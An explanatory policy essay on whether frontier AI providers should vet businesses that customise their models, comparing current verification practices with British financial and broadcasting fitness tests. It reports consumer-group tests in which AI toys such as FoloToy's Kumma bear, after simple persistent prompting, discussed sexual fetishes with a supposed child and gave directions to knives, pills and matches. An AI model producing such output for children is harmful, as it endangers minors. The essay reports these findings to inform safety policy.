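# Should providers of frontier AI models vet the businesses that customise them?

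## Who customises frontier models, and what vetting could mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Few companies can afford to train one. Those that do, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run their own chatbots and sell other businesses access to the underlying models. These companies are called frontier model providers, or providers. The businesses that buy access are deployers, though some providers call them "operators" or "developers". Deployers build the models into products such as customer-service agents, legal assistants and coding tools. The people who use these products are end users.

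Deployers usually customise a model before selling it, meaning they change how it behaves. In broadcasting and finance, a firm must satisfy a regulator that it is honest and competent before it may operate. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether deployers should face a similar requirement, and about whether the provider or the state should judge them.

Other companies often stand between provider and deployer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a paper on rules for businesses that modify models, gives as examples Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, cloud services that make models available to deployers. Google Cloud sells Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Muse alongside Google's own Gemini, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Resellers also buy access and pass it on to smaller customers. The 2025 paper's examples of deployers range from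 individual programmers to Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce.

One hypothetical deployer is a five-person firm that sells a homework tutor for children aged nine to thirteen. The child types in a question or photographs a worksheet, and the tutor helps.

The European Union's AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A school that buys the tutor for its pupils is a deployer under this definition. The firm that builds the tutor and sells it under its own name is instead the "provider" of an AI system and, because it integrates a model into that system, also a "downstream provider". The Act uses "operator" for everyone from manufacturer to importer. In the plainer usage above, the deployer is the firm, not the school.

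### Three ways to change a model

The firm's software connects to the model through an API, an interface that sends each request to the computers running the model and returns the reply.

The cheapest way to customise is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the child normally never sees. The tutor's might fill a page: give hints before answers, keep to school subjects, use short words, tell a child who mentions being hurt to talk to a trusted adult. The model itself doesn't change. The firm's software puts the prompt above the child's text in every request, and the model bases its reply on both. The firm can therefore change how the tutor behaves within a minute by editing the prompt.

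The provider receives the system prompt each time the model processes it, but doesn't necessarily have it on file. OpenAI used to let deployers store reusable prompts on its platform, but in *Deprecations*, its running list of products it is withdrawing, it set 30 November 2026 as the end of that feature and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. The instructions therefore arrive as part of the traffic, and a firm can change them without announcing a new version. If a firm added a line telling the model to keep children chatting for as long as possible, the provider would have to find that line in the requests or hear about it from somebody.

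The provider also cannot delete the line and can only act on the requests. OpenAI may delay a reply while it runs a check, block a single end user whom the deployer has tagged with an identifier or, after repeated violations, end the deployer's access.

A system prompt affects only what the model writes. For anything more the firm connects tools, which are programs that the model can call on: a lookup of the child's past marks, say, and a mailer that sends parents a weekly report. It works like this:

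1. The firm's software lists the tools in its request, with a short description of each and of the inputs it takes.
2. When a tool fits the task, the model returns a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The firm's software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which carries on from there.

The provider can read a tool's description, inputs and results, but usually not the program itself, which runs on the firm's side. A tool that the firm describes as "save note" might file the note or pass it to an advertiser, and the provider would see the same request either way. The provider sees more when it runs the tool itself, as Google does when Gemini searches the web with Google Search. Tools can also reach private data. Microsoft (2026) offers a network arrangement that lets a model search a deployer's internal documents, including customer records,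 without using the public internet. Some tool actions cannot be undone. The provider can refuse the next request but cannot recall an email that has already gone to two thousand parents.

Fine-tuning alters the model itself. The tutor firm would upload examples of the answers it wants, perhaps transcripts of its teachers coaching a child through long division. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. A training run then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it produces answers like those in the examples. Google Cloud describes the result of its own fine-tuning process as a new model that combines newly learned parameters with the original model. Other customers still get the original. The firm's version stays on the provider's machines, where the firm sends its requests.

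Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, but it also gives the provider the best view of what the deployer is doing. The provider has the whole training file before training starts, and a finished model to test before any child uses it. Microsoft scans the file, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and also tests the tuned model. OpenAI's guide describes tests in thirteen categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. None of the categories covers whether the tutor explains fractions correctly, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for things like that. The provider can still refuse to release a tuned model or switch it off later, which removes the customisation too.

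All this assumes that the firm deals with the provider directly. If it buys through a cloud company, the provider may see none of the traffic. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells OpenAI and Anthropic models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to thirty days, though some customers are temporarily exempt. AWS staff may review what its filters flag, but AWS does not share the retained traffic with the model's provider.

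That arrangement is recent. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers at first had to share data with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value lay in being a neutral place between businesses and model companies, InfoQ (2026) reported. AWS now labels the sharing mode "legacy". According to its documentation, some providers require Amazon to carry out human review as a condition of access to their models.

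Resellers make it even harder to see who is customising a model. A reseller with forty small customers may look like a single account, and a violation by one customer can get all forty suspended. In November 2026 Google made generally available a set of labels that let a reseller attach an anonymous code to each request, so that Google can trace a violation to one end user without suspending the rest. The code is tied to the end user rather than to the small business between that user and the reseller.

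### The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers start their own fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5. It later counted thousands of organisations that had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous sixty days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

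OpenAI told developers it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", according to an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The quoted passage does not mention safety.

Other companies still sell fine-tuning, mostly of older, smaller or freely downloadable models. Google made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, but its release notices from the same month for the newer Gemini 4 models list no such option. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, offers a form of fine-tuning for GPT-5 that rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy, but customers need approval first. Microsoft's published retirement schedule lets existing customers keep training the older GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until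 at least April 2027. For everyone else, training was due to end when the base models retired in October 2026. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, put the number of customers using tuned versions of those two models in the hundreds.

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own models, several of Meta's Llama models and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. A new customer will not find the latest model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on any of these lists.

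Cloud platforms have been adding open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. In March 2026, AWS announced a batch that included one from OpenAI and several from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*). Microsoft has done much the same.

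These changes complicate a policy debate that has centred on fine-tuning. In January 2024 Stanford HAI, a research institute, warned that fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) still describes a supply chain in which a provider offers a general model and other firms fine-tune it, and gives two makers of legal assistants as examples. European guidance has a similar focus. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Writing a system prompt uses no training compute, so it can never meet that threshold.

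It is hard to say exactly how far practice has moved. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring for AI systems, as saying that a few specialist firms train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Arize and Tessl, the company Sawers was writing for, both sell products to that second group. But OpenAI also reported fewer uses that need fine-tuning, even though it had a fine-tuning business to lose.

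If they are right, a vetting scheme built around fine-tuning would miss most deployers of frontier models. It would also lose the most convenient point for a check, because prompts and tools involve no training file to scan and no finished model to test before launch. A provider that wanted assurance in advance would have to assess the deployer instead. The model's provider has no role in fine-tuning that moves to open-weight models. A state could still run a check, and so could a cloud company that rents out the machines, but a firm with its own hardware would not be subject to the cloud company's check.

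### What a check could examine, and who could run it

Vetting is any check on a deployer before it gets access, and the demands vary widely. The lightest is an identity check, in which the tutor firm hands over its company registration and the names of its directors and perhaps its owners. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and fuller versions also cover what the customer intends to do. An identity check gives a court or the police somebody to look for, but it provides no information about the tutor itself.

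In a check of purpose, the provider asks what the firm intends to build. A firm can easily write "homework help for children" on a form, and that may well be true at the time. But the firm can rewrite its system prompt whenever it likes, so somebody has to compare the answer with what the product does later to find out whether it is still true.

A fitness test, known in British law as a "fit and proper" test, assesses whether a firm is honest, competent and financially sound enough for the activity. An assessor might ask whether one of the tutor firm's directors once ran a business that sold children's data, whether anyone on the staff understands child protection, and whether the firm has the money to last the school year. Somebody has to weigh evidence to answer these questions, because a passport scan can't. A firm that fails will want reasons and probably an appeal.

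The provider could run any of these checks as a term of its contract. It may see the traffic afterwards and can withdraw access quickly, but it also earns money from the customers it would be judging and may compete with some of them. A state body could compel answers, but it would have to act within the law and obtain the traffic from someone else. Either could hand the work to a third party. This already happens on the private side, where Google Cloud offers its customers Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets verified organisations use certain Claude models for cybersecurity work. On the public side, the AI Act provides for independent bodies that test and certify high-risk AI systems, although they assess the system and not the character of the firm behind it.

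Vetting could cover every deployer, or only sensitive uses such as products for children, medicine or lending. It could also depend on what the model can do, whoever the customer is. Google already takes this last approach with Gemini 4 Neon. The ordinary version is generally available, but a more permissive version for defensive cybersecurity is available only to customers on an approved list.

The three main positions on vetting differ on these choices and would lead to different outcomes for the tutor firm. Supporters of a licensing-style fitness test would require the firm to satisfy an assessor before any pupil uses its product, either because they think every deployer should or because its users are children. Those who would vet only access to dangerous capabilities would let the firm start with the ordinary model and would scrutinise only customers who want the cybersecurity version.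 Advocates of open access would also let it start, and would rely on the provider, regulators and the courts to act if the firm then did something wrong.

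## What providers check today

OpenAI used to review each product before a customer could launch it. After the company opened its API to a waitlist in June 2020, developers who had built something on GPT-3, its language model at the time, had to submit a pre-launch review form. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or "in some cases a turndown". The homework-tutor firm would have had to wait for that reply before children could use its tutor.

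In two days, a reviewer can read a description of a tutor and try it out, but can't learn much about the people behind it. OpenAI later replaced the form with a simplified one.

OpenAI removed the waitlist first, on 18 November 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting at once. OpenAI (2021) gave its progress with safeguards as the reason. It cited models that followed instructions better and a free content filter, and said it could now review applications before they went live and monitor them for misuse. OpenAI therefore kept its review before launch. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the platform, and a company that reads every application by hand needs more staff as that number grows.

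The review ended about a year later, in November 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and announced that it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods instead. In a 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI described the classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) it had built to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It conceded in the same post that it is difficult to classify individual outputs reliably, and even harder to measure their social impact across the whole API.

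In 2022 Microsoft brought facial recognition under a policy called Limited Access, which required customers to apply and describe their intended use. It applied the same policy to OpenAI's models when it put them on general sale through Azure in January 2023. Microsoft has since dropped the application form for most of those models, but it still requires one from customers who want to weaken the content filters or opt out of human review for abuse.

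### Verification at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI still asks some customers for documents, though usually not when they sign up. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, it may require verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models. Some of these require a check on the business, some a check on a person, and some both.

For the business check, the tutor firm would give its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. It would also supply business documents and "accurate information" about its activities or intended use of OpenAI, and might have to prove that the employee filling in the form is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may compare all this with official business or tax records and may run "compliance or risk screening", but it does not explain what it screens for.

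The identity check verifies an individual, who needs a physical government-issued ID, a camera and sometimes a selfie. Photocopies, digital driving licences and company badges do not qualify. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This limit makes it a little harder for one person to collect several verified accounts, but it doesn't establish whether that person can run a service for children.

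OpenAI then approves the business submission, declines it or asks for more information. Its list of common reasons for failure includes blurry photographs, mismatched records, technical faults and an organisation that "does not meet current eligibility requirements", but it does not set out those requirements. Verification results "cannot be manually overridden", and OpenAI gives no further details about a specific decision. Some applicants can retry or appeal, and the notice they receive explains how. A firm that fails may therefore never learn whether OpenAI objected to its business or to a poor scan of a certificate. This is tolerable for a check that any honest firm can pass on a second try with better paperwork, but it would be much harder to defend in a fitness test, which judges the firm itself.

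A refusal also has a limited effect on the firm, because a customer that fails verification keeps the access it already has. If the tutor runs on a model that needs no verification, the firm can go on serving children and loses only the chance to move to whatever it applied for. A firm that passes may still face a separate review for a particular model, and approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another.

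Anthropic began rolling out identity checks "for a few use cases" in 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a customer may have to complete one when using certain capabilities, during what the company calls routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. An outside company, Persona, collects a photograph of a government ID and may also ask for a live selfie. This usually takes under five minutes. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

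It is unclear whether these checks reach deployers. Anthropic's explanation does not mention API customers, and much of it fits consumers better. For example, users can be banned for being under eighteen, and they appeal by logging in to claude.ai, the chatbot's website. The explanation also covers only people, with no equivalent of OpenAI's request for company records or a description of the business. Anthropic uses the data only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It is more accommodating than OpenAI on appeals, since a person who has used up every attempt can write in and Anthropic will "take a look".

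Anthropic does apply one test to companies, based on who owns them. It already refused to sell in some countries, including China, but companies based there could buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation controlled by companies from those countries, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than half owned by such companies, directly or through intermediaries. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to develop competing ones.

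The tutor firm would fail this test if a Chinese publisher bought 51 per cent of it, even if the staff, system prompt and pupils stayed the same, but would pass if a convicted fraudster in London bought the same stake. Banks ask a similar question in their know-your-customer checks. But the rule serves national security and competition, and passing it does not show whether a firm will treat its users well.

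Businesses that use a model through a cloud company may face a different check. In October 2025 AWS opened most of the models on Bedrock to its customers by default, but it kept a one-time form on which new users of Anthropic's models give their name, website and intended use. This is a lighter version of the purpose check that OpenAI dropped in 2022, because nobody has to see the finished product. OpenAI and Anthropic also run trusted access schemes, with further checks, for capabilities they consider dangerous.

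### A toy company signs up

In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, a report on what AI companies ask someone who wants an ordinary account to build a children's toy. The researchers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and noted what each company asked them. They used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

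In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism on what five AI providers asked researchers who sought access to their models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and asked only for basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than fifteen minutes on each.

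The companies are stricter with their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under thirteen from them, and Anthropic bars everyone under eighteen. A ten-year-old who may not open a ChatGPT account can still talk to its underlying model through a toy or the homework tutor. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that it makes no sense for companies with no child-safe chatbot of their own to let anyone with a credit card build one. Cross thinks providers should at least keep a list of every customer who has declared a product for children. In a letter to supporters, PIRG's president, Faye Park (2026), wrote that companies should not be able to "outsource something as important as child safety" to firms nobody knows anything about.

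OpenAI replied that its policies bind every developer who uses the API and prohibit any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises anyone under eighteen. It said it runs classifiers and takes action against developers who break these policies. It did not dispute how little it had asked. It had said earlier that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe and away from unsuitable content. Landymore reports no reply from the other four companies.

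A question at sign-up would have mattered more at some of these companies than at others. OpenAI allows toymakers to use its models, so an honest answer would not necessarily have led to a refusal, but it would have identified a customer for OpenAI to watch. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, so an honest answer should have ended the application. PIRG found at least five AI toys on sale whose makers claim to use Gemini. Either those makers broke Google's rule or their claims were wrong, and Google had not asked the question that would help it tell which.

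The test was limited to one attempt per company in one period, and the group that ran it campaigns for tighter rules. It shows what the companies asked before granting access, but not what they would have noticed later. The bear existed only on a researcher's laptop, with no children talking to it, so it produced little traffic for a classifier to catch. Building it in fifteen minutes also does not prove that it was dangerous, since a careful firm could build a first version of a tutor just as quickly and then spend six months making it safe.

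Anthropic's better result needs the same caution. The company asked the right questions, but they protect children only if somebody acts on the answers. The published results do not show whether Anthropic would have rejected the toymaker, asked for safeguards or filed the reply without acting on it. An applicant could also have lied. Even so, the finding about the other four companies is hard to dismiss, because none of them asked whether children would use the product, although the applicant had apparently put the word "toy" in its name.

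### The FoloToy case

PIRG was thinking of FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore. In November 2025 PIRG had published tests of the company's talking teddy bear, Kumma. Owners could choose which AI model powered the bear, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o. With that model, the bear gave tips for "being a good kisser". After persistent but simple prompting, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and, in one conversation, asked its supposedly young listener which would be the most fun to explore.

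Other answers came from a different company's model. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that when the researchers switched Kumma to a model from Mistral, a French AI developer, it told them where to find knives, pills and matches and how to light the matches. It is easy to lose track of which model gave which answers. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), for example, mentioned the matches and the sexual conversations together when it reported OpenAI's response. The difference matters for vetting because OpenAI could cut off its own model but had no power over what the bear said with Mistral's.

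OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November for violating its policies. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only its Kumma bear. It then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. OpenAI said it monitors developers to prevent them from using its services to harm minors, but the suspension followed PIRG's findings. OpenAI did not say that its own monitoring had detected the bear's conversations earlier.

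The toys were back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent "a full week" on review and testing and had strengthened its moderation. Landymore then found two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on the web page where customers choose Kumma's model. Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI had restored access, and the article's headline stated it as fact. But neither company had confirmed it, and a menu option is weak evidence of which model the toy actually uses.

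FoloToy's account from the following month, *Building AI Toys for Families*, doesn't settle the matter. The company described the pause in sales as a choice, not a regulatory requirement. It said it had tightened its content rules in a software layer that users cannot change, and that its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default. It did not name the model then in use, but it quoted PIRG's follow-up test, which found Kumma "better behaved".

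*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) found that FoloToy's Kumma had improved and was back on sale in December, while the terms of OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy were still undisclosed. In January 2026, *ChatGPT in children's toys* (Creative Collaboration, 2026) described the suspension as indefinite. By December, OpenAI was also trying to find out whether another toymaker was using its API, so it cannot have vetted that company.

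In March, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Both statements could be true if FoloToy was getting the model from somewhere other than its old account. PIRG's report raised the possibility that FoloToy was lying about its model. Landymore thought it more than possible that FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, and also suggested that it might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which do not include GPT-5.1. A cloud company or a reseller could also have supplied GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not offer an explanation that would show which of these was true.

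The bear improved, and OpenAI's suspension may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of the bad publicity, the lost sales before Christmas and the switch to a newer model. It is also unclear whether the suspension kept FoloToy from using OpenAI's models for more than a couple of weeks.

Other toys have since shown similar faults. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday report, and two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and gave directions to hazardous things in the home. The panda produced a ten-point list of places to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a reviewer who tried either toy for a few minutes before launch, as OpenAI's staff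 might have done in 2021, could easily have passed it.

The newest check on toymakers comes from Amazon. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the company said brands selling AI toys on its site must be "pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". Amazon can apply this rule to a toy whichever company's model it uses, which no model provider can do. The rule doesn't cover toys sold through a toymaker's own website, or products like the homework tutor that aren't sold through a shop.

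### Refusals, bans and appeals

Providers disclose why they turn customers away, but very little about how often. Anthropic lists four reasons for banning an account after an identity check: repeated violations of its usage policy, creation from an unsupported location, violations of its terms of service, and use by someone under eighteen. OpenAI lists common reasons for a failed verification. Neither company's explanation of its checks gives the number of applicants, the share who fail, or the share who succeed on appeal.

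In 2025 Anthropic published half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals on its transparency pages. The totals did not separate businesses from individual chatbot subscribers, so they cannot show how often Anthropic removes a deployer. OpenAI publishes reports on groups it has caught misusing its models, such as fraud rings and covert propaganda campaigns. OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and the reports concern deliberate abuse more than businesses whose products turned out badly.

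This gap makes it difficult to judge whether the present checks are too strict or too lax. OpenAI's risk screening would be a serious barrier if it rejected one business in five, and would probably turn away some honest firms, but it would be closer to a formality if it rejected one in ten thousand. A count of deployers suspended after launch, with the reason and the source of the complaint, would also show how many problems providers find themselves and how many they learn about from groups like PIRG. The public knows of FoloToy's suspension because OpenAI confirmed it to PIRG and to reporters who asked. OpenAI did not disclose what FoloToy would have to do to regain access.

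## The case for a licensing-style fitness test

The argument for a fitness test starts from the deployer's control over how a model is used. A provider trains a general model and tests it for general faults. A tutoring company that customises the model then decides that nine-year-olds will talk to it, writes instructions the children never see, and chooses whether it can email their parents. A model that passed all the provider's tests could still harm children if the company told it to keep them chatting past bedtime.

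Supporters would judge the firm as well as its product because the firm can replace an approved system prompt the next day. The people who write the prompts change less often. If they are honest and know something about children, an assessor has some reason to trust their future decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, reasons similarly. According to the FCA Handbook's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, one purpose of checking a firm's staff is to help ensure that the firm meets the rules.

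The usual alternative is to let the firm launch and make it pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits deter poorly when the person who causes harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued. Both could apply to the firm behind the tutor. A parent who finds an alarming conversation can't tell whether the firm's prompt, the provider's model or bad luck produced it, and doesn't have the records that might show which. Other harms are even harder to detect. If a lending assistant steers some applicants towards worse loans, they have no other offers to compare theirs with.

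The other difficulty is that a five-person limited company with £40,000 in the bank cannot pay a £2 million judgment, and its founders usually won't have to pay the rest themselves. Even full payment would not undo the harm to a child who has acted on advice about self-harm.

Shavell also gave two reasons to prefer lawsuits: firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and pursuing the few who do harm costs less than examining everybody. Compulsory insurance might also ensure that firms can pay for the harm they cause without anyone judging the founders' honesty, though it would do little about harm nobody notices. The case for a fitness test is therefore strongest where users can't easily notice harm and the damage is hard to undo. This is much truer of a homework tutor than of a tool that sorts a company's invoices.

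FoloToy's suspension suggests a more practical argument. When a provider bans an account, another provider or a cloud company may not know about it. In British finance, a refusal or a lost licence counts against the people involved when they next apply, even at a different firm. Under a similar scheme for AI, a director whose toy company had lost its permission would have to explain why before opening a tutoring company.

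### How British finance tests firms and managers

British law sets separate tests for a financial firm and the people who run it. The test for the firm is in the FCA Handbook's *COND 2.5 Suitability*, which reproduces the statute and adds guidance. A firm must be "a fit and proper person having regard to all the circumstances". These include the complexity of its business, the interests of consumers, and whether its managers "have adequate skills and experience and act with probity". The FCA may also consider whether the firm has been open with regulators and has proper internal controls, and whether it or anyone connected with it has a criminal conviction, a refused licence or a past insolvency.

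For individuals, the FCA gives most weight to three criteria, and the FCA Handbook's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* lists the evidence for each:

- Honesty, integrity and reputation covers convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, disciplinary proceedings, dismissals, bans on acting as a director, and whether the person has been truthful with regulators.
- Competence and capability covers training, experience, and whether the person has enough time for the job.
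- Financial soundness covers unpaid court judgments and bankruptcy. Having little money does not disqualify anyone, and the FCA doesn't normally ask for a statement of assets.

A conviction does not automatically end an application. The FCA considers how serious and how old the offence is, whether it is relevant to the role, and what the person has done since. When someone has broken the financial rules, the assessor should also consider how vulnerable the people affected were. According to the guidance, it is impossible to produce a definitive list of relevant matters. An assessor can therefore respond to misconduct that nobody foresaw, but an applicant cannot be sure in advance of passing.

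The strictest procedure applies to senior managers. A firm applies for approval of a named person in a particular role, and section 61 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the regulator grant it only if satisfied that the person is fit and proper for that role. The regulator can attach conditions or approve the person for a limited period. It has three months to decide, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested.

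Below that level, the firm itself must assess and certify employees whose roles could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Under section 63F of the same Act, each certificate lasts twelve months, so the firm has to repeat the assessment every year. If it refuses a certificate, it must tell the employee in writing what it proposes to do and why.

Approval of a senior manager has no such expiry date, but the regulator can withdraw it. Section 63 requires the firm to consider at least once a year whether there are grounds for withdrawal, and to report any it finds. To withdraw approval, the regulator must issue a warning notice and then, if it goes ahead, a decision notice. The manager and the firm can take the decision to a tribunal.

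Parts of this system may soon disappear. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out plans to remove certification from the statute, including the yearly renewal, after most consultation respondents supported this. For some senior roles, firms would make their own assessment and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that relevant staff are competent and suitable. The necessary law has not yet passed. In late November, the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page showed the bill before the House of Commons.

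The FCA acknowledges that the changes could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, EconoTimes reported. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers share this concern about the move from approval to notification. Anyone who wants to copy British finance therefore has to choose between the stricter and lighter versions. The tutor firm would wait up to three months for a regulator to approve its head of product under the stricter version, while under the lighter one it would assess that person itself, give the regulator their name, and start work.

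### Applying the criteria to the tutor firm

Some of the financial criteria would apply to the tutor firm with little change, but others assume things that a small software business doesn't have.

| Criterion | Evidence the firm could produce | What a provider could verify | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and past record | Criminal-record certificates, references, a list of past companies | Company registers and published findings of courts and regulators | Yes |
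| Openness with the assessor | Full answers about users, purpose and earlier suspensions | Whether the traffic matches the answers, if the provider can see it | Yes |
| Competence | Child-protection training, teaching experience, results of tests on the tutor | Whether certificates are genuine, and how the tutor behaves in a trial | Partly |
| Internal controls | A log of prompt changes, a named approver, a procedure for complaints | Changes that show up in requests, but not who approved them | Yes |
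| Financial soundness | Accounts, insurance, no unpaid court judgments | Filed accounts and the insurance policy | Partly |
| Money-laundering controls, auditors and actuaries | Very little | Payment details | Mostly not |

The honesty criterion is easy to transfer from licensing to AI, but in many cases it would reveal little. Five graduates who have never run a company have no history of refused licences or problems with regulators, and nearly all such applicants would pass. The criterion would do more to stop people who have already caused trouble elsewhere, but assessors would need a shared record of those people, and AI providers do not publish one.

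Competence is harder to assess. Financial regulators can require specific qualifications for specific jobs. Child protection and teaching have established training, so an assessor could reasonably expect somebody at the tutor firm to have it, but there is no comparable qualification for writing a system prompt. An assessor would do better to ask for results, such as how the tutor responded in two hundred long conversations with testers posing as children, and what the firm changed afterwards. That begins to look like a product test, which a dishonest firm could pass even if an honest but incompetent one failed.

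The financial soundness of banks and brokers matters directly to their customers because these firms hold their customers' money. The tutor holds no savings, so an assessor would mainly want to know whether the firm can pay compensation and keep paying someone to read complaints. An insurance policy is better evidence that it can pay compensation than a search for old bankruptcies.

The rule about named managers may transfer best. The tutor firm could name one director who is responsible for the system prompt, the connected tools and the response when a child reports abuse. A provider could require this in its contract without any new law. But without a regulator, the director would risk only the firm's access to the model, whereas a financial manager who loses approval may struggle to find similar work anywhere in the industry.

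The FCA's own guidance gives some reason to doubt that a private company should run the whole test. It says that employers need not normally monitor their staff's private lives, and that they will often rely on convictions and official findings because they have limited means to investigate. It also says that an employer may reasonably leave the FCA to judge damage to public confidence, because the FCA is better placed to do so. A model provider may know less about an applicant than an employer knows about its staff, because it may have only the details the applicant entered in a form.

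A provider's procedures would also need to change. Under the financial regime, applicants who are refused get reasons and can appeal to an independent tribunal. OpenAI offers far less to businesses that fail verification. A provider could offer both by contract, but it would have to pay people to write the reasons and an outsider to hear the appeals.

### How broadcasting tests licence holders

Broadcasting law is less detailed than financial law. Section 3 of Britain's Broadcasting Act 1990 forbids the regulator, now Ofcom, from granting a licence unless it is satisfied that the applicant is "a fit and proper person to hold it". If Ofcom later ceases to be satisfied, it must do all it can to ensure that the person does not keep the licence. The Act does not define "fit and proper", and there is no annual certificate. Ofcom can reconsider a broadcaster's fitness whenever serious new evidence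 appears.

If a newspaper reported that the tutor firm had been selling children's transcripts, a continuing duty would require the assessor to reconsider the firm's fitness then, without waiting for a renewal date. This suits a product that can change in a minute. But the duty works only if the assessor learns of problems, whether from complaints, journalists or access to the traffic.

American broadcasting law lists qualities that a fitness test could examine. Under section 308 of the Communications Act of 1934, applicants for a broadcasting licence must supply the information the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires about their citizenship, "character, and financial, technical, and other qualifications". Under section 309, the FCC may grant a licence only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. It must hold a hearing if it cannot make that finding or if important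 facts are in dispute. Licences last up to eight years.

"Character" could cover almost anything, but in a 1986 policy statement the FCC narrowed it to focus on lies told to the commission, breaches of communications law, and some kinds of misconduct that a court or another authority had already established. In 1990 it added all felony convictions.

The emphasis on lies to the regulator would transfer unusually well, because a provider can compare a firm's description of its product with its system prompt, even though it can't easily find out whether the founder cheated a previous business partner. For example, a firm might have described its product as a tool for adult learners when its system prompt begins by greeting a nine-year-old. If the model is sold through a cloud company, the cloud company would have to make this comparison.

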